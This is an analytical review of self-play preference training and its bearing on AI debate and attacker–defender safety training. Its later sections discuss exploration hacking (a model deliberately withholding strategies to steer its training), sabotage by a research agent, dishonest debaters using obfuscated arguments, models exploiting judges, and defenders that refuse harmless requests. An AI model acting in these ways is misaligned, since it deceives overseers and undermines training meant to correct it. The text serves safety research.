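### Confident wins between near-identical answers

Chen and colleagues set out to fix a failure that starts with the judge, PairRM. It often gives one answer a high probability of winning even when the two answers mean almost the same thing. They measured similarity with a small text-embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Even at similarities above 0.9, PairRM's win probabilities were still far from 50%. The pattern was the same with two other embedding models.

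SPPO's loss turns this error into a strong training signal. If the judge gives a 70% win rate to an answer that differs from its rivals only in trivial wording, the step size of 1,000 sets a target of raising the answer's log-probability by 200. The model then learns whatever small feature raised the win rate. The opponent's moves don't contribute to this problem.

S-SPPO shrinks the lead in proportion to the similarity S of the two answers:

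calibrated lead = (1 − S) × original lead

At a similarity of 0.95, the target of 200 falls to 10. A second change penalises the model for giving the better and the worse answer nearly the same internal representation.

Chen and colleagues prove that the calibrated game is still constant-sum, because S is the same in both directions, and conclude that SPPO's convergence guarantee carries over. But the guarantee then applies to the calibrated game, whose equilibrium can differ from the original's. Shrinking a margin doesn't reverse it, so a Condorcet winner stays one as long as no similarity reaches 1. In a cycle, however, the equilibrium depends on the sizes of the margins. Suppose y1 and y2 in the earlier three-response cycle have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs are unrelated. The equilibrium policy then chooses y1 and y2 48% of the time each and y3 only 5% of the time. This policy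 has an exploitability of 0.07 in the original game. That matters if the original game is closer to the truth, but the calibrated game is closer if the judge really is wrong about near-identical answers.

The proof also covers a different formula from the one in the algorithm. The proof's formula shrinks the lead for each pair of answers separately, while the algorithm shrinks an answer's average lead by one overall similarity. The two formulas can move an answer's probability in opposite directions. Suppose an answer has a spurious lead of 0.4 over a near-copy of itself (similarity 1) and trails an unrelated answer by 0.2 (similarity 0). Shrinking each lead separately removes the spurious one and leaves an average of −0.1, so training should make the answer less likely. Shrinking the average instead halves it from 0.1 to 0.05, so training makes the answer more likely. The version that Chen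 and colleagues ran is cruder still, because it uses only the similarity between the best and worst of the five samples.

Their bound on the effect of the second change is also too loose to be useful. They show that the equilibrium's exploitability rises by at most 2λM, where λ is the weight of the change and M is the largest value the penalty can take. They set λ to 1, and similarities between normalised representations can reach 1, so M is 1 and the bound is 2, but exploitability never exceeds one half.

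S-SPPO did somewhat better than SPPO. With the newer GPT-4 Turbo judge, the Llama model's length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 44.8% for SPPO, 46.2% with calibrated leads only, 45.2% with the representation penalty only, and 47.5% with both. The changes added about five seconds to a round that takes just over an hour. But the SPPO score comes from a released model while the others come from new training runs, and the paper lists only one score per configuration. In experiments by Nan and colleagues, scores under a GPT-4 Turbo judge varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.1 points, so gains of 1 to 3 points are plausible but uncertain.

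S-SPPO raises Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 30.8%, an increase of 80%. Chen and colleagues also claim that the rate doubles, but they start from 14.7%, which is the win rate without length control.

Penalizing a model for straying from its starting point seems to deal with PairRM as a judge at least as well as S-SPPO does. With the penalties that Tang and colleagues added to SPPO, Mistral reached 35.4% and Llama 43.7%, compared with 30.8% and 41.0% for S-SPPO. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Tang and colleagues tuned their method for each model, but both results suggest that training without some restraint fits PairRM's errors.

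### Drift towards longer answers

Answer length is the clearest example of drift over rounds. In the DNO runs by Tsai and colleagues, the Llama model's average answer grew from 2,237 characters to 3,281, then 3,626, then 3,786. Mistral's grew more than fivefold, from 1,375 to 7,506. By the last round, about 5% of the Llama model's answers reached or nearly reached the generation limit, so a few very long answers raise the average.

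Both the judge and the loss can make answers longer during training. The rating instructions did not control for length, and judges tend to favour longer answers. Contrastive losses such as DPO's can also widen the gap between winner and loser by lengthening the output, as Tsai and colleagues note. Because a preference for length isn't cyclic, self-play moves steadily toward longer answers, and every round can beat the last while the answers get worse for readers. A KL penalty, or a judge that corrects for length, slows this drift, but finding the equilibrium more accurately would not.

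AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to adjust for answer length, and this adjustment may not work for answers of 5,000 characters or more. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated it at that length. In their ablations, removing the teacher's answers or the older data lowered the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 9 points but changed the uncorrected win rate against GPT-4o by less than one point. The full method also wrote by far the longest answers in that comparison, so part of its advantage depends on the adjustment.

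Drift can also show up as a loss of variety, with the model answering in fewer and fewer ways. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for the representation penalty, but their ablation tests the penalty only through win rates. A win rate can rise while variety falls, because a judge that sees one pair at a time can't tell that the model answers every prompt in the same style. Measuring variety requires many answers to the same prompt, and ideally a comparison with the starting model. In games with a single best answer, some loss of variety is expected at equilibrium, so the measurement would also have to distinguish that from collapse onto answers that merely please the judge.

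### What a win rate says about exploitability

AlpacaEval measures how often a model beats one fixed opponent, while exploitability depends on the worst opponent. If the win rate is below 50%, the shortfall is therefore a lower bound on exploitability under the benchmark's judge. The Llama model trained with SPPO won 39.9% of its uncorrected comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after three rounds, so its exploitability was at least 0.10. The base model won 22.6%, so its exploitability was at least 0.27. Training lowered the bound, but the true value could be much higher for both models. S-SPPO won 52.2% against GPT-4 Turbo under the newer judge, and a win rate above 50% gives no useful lower bound on exploitability.

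A better opponent for this purpose may be a program that gives the same adversarially written text to every prompt. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and co-authors in which such a program achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Under that judge, GPT-4 Turbo's own answers therefore have an exploitability of roughly 0.37. A model at the exact equilibrium of the judge's game would have to win at least half the time against this worthless text, which ordinary good answers evidently do not. Reaching equilibrium is desirable only if the judge is hard to fool, and a high benchmark score does not prove that it is. The trained models may not exploit the judge in this way, but their scores would not reveal it if they did.

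Using the same model for training and evaluation makes the scores even harder to interpret. In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, served as an opponent and judged the results. Li and co-authors (2026), cited by Tsai and colleagues, found that judges favour models trained on data from a related model. Their measure of this leakage averaged about 24% when the judge itself had generated the data and 3–9% when the two models came from the same family. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the rater reduced the Llama model's gain against GPT-4o from 13.6 to 8.4 points. GPT-4o may be a better rater, or it may prefer answers resembling its own when it acts as judge, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Tsai and colleagues did not report whether GPT-4o still wrote the teacher's answers in that run.

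These experiments also hardly test the main argument for the game, which is that it can handle preferences that no score represents. The reward model that Nan and colleagues used can't express cyclic preferences, and neither can DNO's ratings. PairRM and the Gemma judge compare pairs directly and could in principle express cycles, but using them in training doesn't show that cycles occurred or that handling them improved the results. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test intransitive preferences or involve human readers.

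#### Measuring it more directly

Tiapkin and colleagues calculated exploitability in their small games, where they could compute the best reply, but used pairwise win rates for the language models. Those win rates define a game with four policies. Nash Prox beat the other three, online DPO beat online IPO, and both of those beat the starting model, so there was no cycle. The win rates imply that exploitability is at least 0.06 for online IPO and at least 0.03 for online DPO. The lower bound for Nash Prox is zero because none of the other three models beats it, but a model outside this set might.

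A developer could test exploitability more strongly by freezing the finished model, training a second copy to beat it under the same judge, and reporting the copy's win rate. That rate minus one half is a lower bound on exploitability, and it gets tighter as the copy improves. The test would take modest compute. Nan and colleagues measured about 7 GPU-hours per round for INPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, so three rounds against a frozen opponent would take roughly 22 GPU-hours. Reading the copy's answers would also show whether it won by exploiting the judge.

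Cycling is even easier to check, by comparing each saved model with every earlier one. Six rounds and the starting model make 21 pairs, and a model that beats its predecessor but loses to an older version would suggest cycling. A decline against an outside benchmark, such as INPO's fall from 54.0% to 45.6%, could come from either cycling or over-optimisation of the judge. If the model is cycling, some earlier model should beat the latest one under the judge used in training. If it is over-optimising, the latest model should keep winning under that judge but lose under others.

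## What carries over to jointly trained debaters

AI debate is a training method in which two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 to supervise systems whose work people can't check directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a software project. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to one step of the calculation, and finally to which version of a library the software uses, which a person can settle without reading the code.

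Debate is zero-sum, like the preference game, so a developer can train debaters in much the same way, by having models play each other and reinforcing what wins. Developers hope that honest debaters win at equilibrium, because a good opponent can expose a false claim but can't refute a true one. This reasoning only works near equilibrium, since a false answer can win as easily as a true one if neither debater has learned to find flaws.

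### What a safety case needs from training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument has four main claims:

1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
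2. At any such equilibrium, the agent answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. The deployment setting can tolerate that many errors.

At the intended equilibrium, neither debater can raise its average payoff by switching to another policy. To show that training has reached it, a developer would need to prove that models with realistic computing power can play an approximate equilibrium, and show that training has settled at a local equilibrium that is also an approximate global one.

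Buhl and colleagues suggest two signs that training has converged: further training brings diminishing returns, and the outputs look reasonable. Diminishing returns are weak evidence, because a policy that cycles through strategies can also stop improving against its older versions.

A better suggestion of theirs is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further, which is the exploitability test described earlier for language models. But if the opponent comes from the same model, it may miss the same arguments as the frozen debater.

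Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They admit that ranking this as the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch", and that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. As evidence that training could find the equilibrium at all, they cite a fast algorithm for games small enough to write out as a table, but they call this evidence weak because debate is not such a game.

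The agent keeps training during deployment, so its latest policy is always the one in use. A guarantee for the average of all past policies doesn't cover that latest policy, so the last-iterate theorems in the Nash learning literature are more relevant to debate than the older regret bounds.

### Debaters with different roles

In the preference game, one model can play both sides because the players are interchangeable. Debaters usually aren't interchangeable, since the one defending the true answer may have the easier task. When they aren't, Swamy and colleagues' proof that a single player is enough doesn't apply, and no policy is guaranteed to win half the time in the harder role.

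Assigning the sides at random makes the game symmetric again, averaged over the two assignments. The prompt specifies which answer the model should defend, so one policy covers both roles. A developer can also train two separate models. The sum of their average regrets then bounds how much the two could gain by deviating from their average policies, so the older guarantee still holds, though this requires a second network. Sokota and colleagues proved their last-iterate theorem for two-player zero-sum games in general, so it doesn't require identical players either.

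### Replies that depend on the opponent

In the preference game, neither player sees the other's response, and the payoff is linear in each policy's probabilities. Now suppose each debater opens and then replies after reading both openings. If π and π' are their policies, the probability of openings a and b followed by replies a' and b' is

π(a) · π(a'|a, b) · π'(b) · π'(b'|a, b)

The payoff multiplies two of the first debater's probabilities together, so it is no longer linear in the probabilities the model sets at each turn. It is still linear in the probabilities of complete plans, where a plan is an opening and a reply to every opening the opponent might make. Von Neumann's theorem therefore still applies, and an equilibrium exists.

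The regret bound is much weaker here, however. Suppose there are only 1,000 possible speeches per turn. A player in the preference game chooses among 1,000 responses, and the earlier bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.05 after about 1,400 rounds of mirror descent. A debater chooses one of 1,000 openings and a reply to each of the opponent's 1,000 openings, which makes 1000¹⁰⁰¹ possible plans. The logarithm of this number is 1,001 times the logarithm of 1,000, so the same guarantee takes about 1.4 million rounds. A network that generalises from one opening to similar ones should learn much faster, but the bound doesn't account for that.

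#### Conversations judged as a whole

Two extensions of the preference game cover several turns, but in both, each player holds a separate conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) has the model hold two conversations that start from the same prompt, with a fixed model in the role of the user. A judge then compares the finished conversations. The paper's algorithm, MTPO, runs mirror descent with a KL penalty at every turn. A reply's value is the probability that the resulting conversation beats a complete conversation by the current policy, minus future KL penalties.

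The final policy converges to the regularised equilibrium in the tabular setting. With H turns, the divergence from it after t rounds is at most

32 · H · Q² / (τ² · (t + 1))

where Q limits the size of the values and can be as large as 4τH · log(1/μ_min), with μ_min the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any reply. For ten turns of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and τ = 0.01, this bound guarantees a divergence of 0.1 only after more than five trillion rounds.

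Debate breaks the proof at a more basic point. The proof adds up the divergences at each turn, weighted by how often the equilibrium policy would reach that turn. Because the user's behaviour never changes, the weights stay the same between rounds and the improvements accumulate. If the other speaker is a debater who is also learning, the weights change every round, and progress under one set of weights may not be progress under the next. Poker algorithms solve a similar problem by weighting each situation by how likely the opponent's moves are to lead to it.

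Shani and co-authors ran their experiments on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, using small models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained the teacher, and Gemini Ultra judged the lessons. A variant of MTPO that, like Nash-MD, plays against a mixture of its own policy and the reference policy won 86% of its comparisons with RLHF on whole conversations. The neural-network version drops the penalty that keeps each step small, so it differs slightly from the algorithm in the theorem.

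#### Conversations judged turn by turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, have the judge compare the conversations at every turn and add up the results. Their algorithm, OMPO, extends optimistic mirror descent to this setting and keeps its faster convergence rate for the average policy. The guarantee doesn't cover the final policy.

OMPO works with the probability that a policy reaches a particular point in the conversation and gives a particular reply there. The payoff is linear in these probabilities because each player's conversation unfolds independently of the other's. In a debate, what one model says affects which points the other reaches, so these probabilities depend on both players and the proof doesn't apply as written.

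In small simulated worlds, OMPO reached very low exploitability after 100 updates, while the ordinary version needed 2,000. The evidence on language models is more limited. After three rounds, Mistral-7B's average score on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations rose from 6.22 to 6.78 out of 10, compared with 6.58 for SPPO. The practical version scores each reply only by the judge's preference at that turn. Wu, Viano and colleagues tested the effect of considering the rest of the conversation in their simpler, non-optimistic method. This improved the win rate slightly in the first two rounds, but the final win rate was about the same. The gain probably comes from training on more turns rather than planning ahead.

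### Training debaters by self-play

The closest experiment on debate itself is in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which used reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then replied once. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human judgments of earlier debates so that its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

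The debater was an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model fine-tuned on debate transcripts. In each of two training rounds, it debated itself. On each of one side's turns, it produced two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end and used the judge's final confidence as the reward. They then trained the model on 7,512 pairs of speeches with a modified form of DPO. The second round started again from the fine-tuned model and used the pairs from both rounds, so the final debater learned from both an older and a newer opponent.

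The trained debater beat the fine-tuned model 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 more correct answers on the 433 test questions. The training never used the correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues also trained "consultants", models that argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. These became more convincing too, but the judge was no more accurate. The debaters' win rates under a different, untrained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the training judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that an opponent makes it harder for a model to succeed by exploiting one judge's quirks.

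The experiment doesn't show that training reached an equilibrium. Arnesen and colleagues measured win rates between saved versions of the debater, all from the last round of training. Two rounds are too few to reveal circling, and nobody trained a new opponent against the final debater. Arnesen and colleagues also expect further training to improve accuracy, so they don't regard the debater as finished.

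Refutation made little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants' speeches side by side, although the consultants had not seen each other's arguments. It was as accurate after debates with only an opening speech as after debates with replies. In effect, the models were playing something close to the preference game, writing two texts almost independently for a judge to compare. That makes the preference-game results more relevant to this experiment, but less relevant to the kind of debate that a safety case needs, in which an honest model wins by finding the flaw in its opponent's argument.

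#### Arguments that a model rarely makes

The starting model may almost never write a decisive rebuttal. Missing one in a debate can let the wrong side win, whereas missing a rare response in the preference game usually makes the answer slightly worse.

If the starting model produces the decisive rebuttal once in a million speeches, the roughly 30,000 speeches in Arnesen and colleagues' two rounds of training had about a 3% chance of including it even once. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point also limits how much training can increase the rebuttal's frequency. At the settings they used, the exact solution of their loss multiplies a speech's odds by exp(14 × its gain in the judge's confidence). If the rebuttal raises that confidence from 30% to 100%, its odds rise about 18,000-fold, but it still appears less than 2% of the time.

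The theorems for the regularised game still hold in such a case, because they guarantee convergence to whatever equilibrium the penalty allows. At that equilibrium, a false claim can go unrefuted in 98% of debates. A weaker penalty would fix this in theory, but training would converge more slowly and the debater would still have to find the rebuttal. Exploration hacking makes this problem worse, because a model could deliberately produce a rebuttal only rarely.

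### Attackers and defenders trained together

Safety training is a harder test of joint training than the debate experiment. An attacker model rewrites a request to make a defender model misjudge it. The defender should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. As in debate, the two models have different roles, and the defender's reply depends on what the attacker wrote.

#### One model in both roles

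Self-RedTeam (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*) uses one model for both roles in a zero-sum game. The model writes a prompt, answers it, and learns from both roles' rewards in the same update. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found it critical to normalise the rewards separately for each role, because the two roles push the shared parameters in opposite directions.

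They prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The defender could always refuse, which earns a reward of zero, so its equilibrium payoff is at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender a lower reward, the attacker would switch to it. The defender therefore earns at least zero on every prompt, which they take to mean that the response is safe. If the defender randomises, this holds only for its average reward on each prompt, so some responses could still be harmful. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium.

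A model can meet the guarantee and still be useless. Suppose refusal is the best possible reply to a harmful request. If the attacker sends only harmful requests and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues avoid it by having the attacker send harmless requests too and penalising the defender for refusing them. They also reward the attacker for keeping a request's original intent, and they can mix in ordinary training on helpful answers to preserve conversational quality. These additions make the model more useful, but the game used in training then differs from the one in the theorem.

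Training against a changing defender reportedly produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed one, where the attacks settled into a few patterns. This is a reason to train both sides together, but it isn't evidence that the training converges.

#### Two models and two rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender, at the same time. For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender answers each twice. A judge compares the results in pairs, and both models then take a training step with a loss such as online DPO or IPO.

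AdvGame is deliberately not zero-sum, because an attacker that received the opposite of the defender's reward could win by making the defender write gibberish. It instead rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. As a result, the minimax theorem no longer applies, and low regret no longer implies that the average policies form a Nash equilibrium. Debate avoids this problem because its payoffs are zero-sum by design.

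Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has a unique equilibrium when every probability can be set independently. The defender answers each prompt separately, and a KL penalty makes its best reply unique, whatever the attacker does. The attacker then has a unique best policy against that defender. If this is right, the game has no cycles, because the defender's target does not change when the attacker does.

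But the defender sees only the rewritten prompt, while its reward depends on whether the original request was harmful. If harmful and harmless requests can lead to the same text, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker writes that text for each kind, so it again changes as the attacker trains. A judge that rejects rewrites with a different meaning makes such overlap less likely, but the attacker's reward encourages ambiguity.

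#### What kept training stable

The table shows the share of adversarial requests on two benchmarks that led the defender built on Qwen2.5-7B to give a harmful answer.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| AdvGame with online DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| No running average of parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% |
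| Numerical scores and GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% |

Training the attacker halved the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Generating the training samples from a running average of each model's recent parameters mattered much more. Nash Prox also uses a running average, but as an anchor in the loss rather than to generate samples.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a score for each response, was unstable, with large swings in reward. The setups being compared differ in both the training method and the kind of judgment. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or rewards might help.

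The protection against refusing everything worked only partly. The Llama-3.1-8B defender answered 69.9% of the harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8% before training. The Qwen defender's rate fell less, from 100% to 94.4%. On XSTest, another test of excessive refusal, the Llama defender improved from 84.4% to 88.0%.

Paulus and colleagues also ran three automated attack methods against the finished models, which comes closer to testing exploitability than using a fixed list of prompts. Against the Qwen defender, these succeeded in 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of cases, while AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request, succeeded in 11.3%. The most successful method produces unreadable text, which the KL penalty discourages AdvGame's attacker from writing. Training can therefore be close to equilibrium among readable prompts and still leave the defender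 vulnerable to other prompts. Debate has the same problem, because an equilibrium between two models that avoid certain arguments isn't an equilibrium against a model that uses them.

### How much to infer from the preference game

Debate keeps most of the mathematical structure of preference games, which is a reason for optimism. An equilibrium exists, random assignment of sides allows a single model to train against itself, and the outward spiral has known remedies. The debate experiment also produced a clearly stronger debater using self-play with a DPO-style loss, as several preference-game methods do. The attacker–defender experiments show that paired comparisons and averaged parameters can keep two models learning against each other for many more updates than the two rounds of the debate experiment.

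The stability seen in preference games may not carry over to jointly trained debaters, because the stable runs probably used easy games in which cyclic preferences played little part. They don't show how training behaves when the best move depends heavily on the opponent's. Debate is meant to be that kind of game, because a good rebuttal answers a particular argument. The debate experiment doesn't show this either, because replies hardly affected its results.

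The preference-game results are a good guide to which methods to try with jointly trained debaters, but they are weaker evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. A safety case needs a measured bound on how much either debater could still gain by changing its strategy alone. None of the language-model experiments provides one, although Paulus and colleagues' attacks on finished models come closest.

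### An equilibrium can be dishonest

Even exact convergence wouldn't make the debaters honest. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits all possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent can tell from the test that this is false but can't find the factors, so it can only guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range and repeats the claim. In this form of debate, the false answer usually wins even when both models play as well as they can.

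This is an obfuscated argument, a known obstacle that also arose in early experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate to deal with it. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover earns a reward only by correctly saying whether a probability is too high or too low, and it chooses which claim to examine next. In the example, the estimator could call each range 90% likely to contain no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't reliably point to a mistake.

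The method rejects correct answers when every way of breaking them down into smaller claims is too sensitive to small errors in those claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When two thirds of studies support a drug, for example, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

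#### A different kind of equilibrium

The guarantee for prover–estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a policy and the other then chooses its best reply. The order makes no difference in the preference game, but that result requires every mixture of policies to be available, and prover–estimator debate limits how much each side can compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's reward low, but not that one estimator can do this against every prover.

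Self-play between equal copies is unsuitable because the estimator may need more computing power than the prover. With ten smaller claims per step, the upper bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The estimator should also stay close to its best reply as the prover changes, which suggests giving it several training steps for each one the prover takes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer could use the prover's average reward to tell whether training had succeeded. This works only if the estimator is near its best response. A weak estimator, or one that holds back, lets a dishonest prover earn a high reward, so the average reward would be most misleading in the case that exploration guarantees are meant to rule out.

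The equilibrium must also be very precise. If the debate starts with a claim of sensitivity ρ and goes through d further levels, the prover's correct answers are worth about 1/ρ^(d+1) in reward. The theorem guarantees that the prover is right more than 95% of the time only if neither side can gain more than one hundredth of that amount by deviating. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the limit is about 0.00004, while the reward from a single debate can be about 1. If the reward varies by 0.1 from one debate to the next, estimating its average to that accuracy takes about 6.5 million debates. The preference-game experiments couldn't reliably detect differences a thousand times larger.

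#### The judge again

The theorem assumes that human judgment is correct on the smallest claims. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Training averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would do most of the judging and add its own errors. As in the preference game, a debater closer to the equilibrium exploits the judge's systematic errors more consistently.
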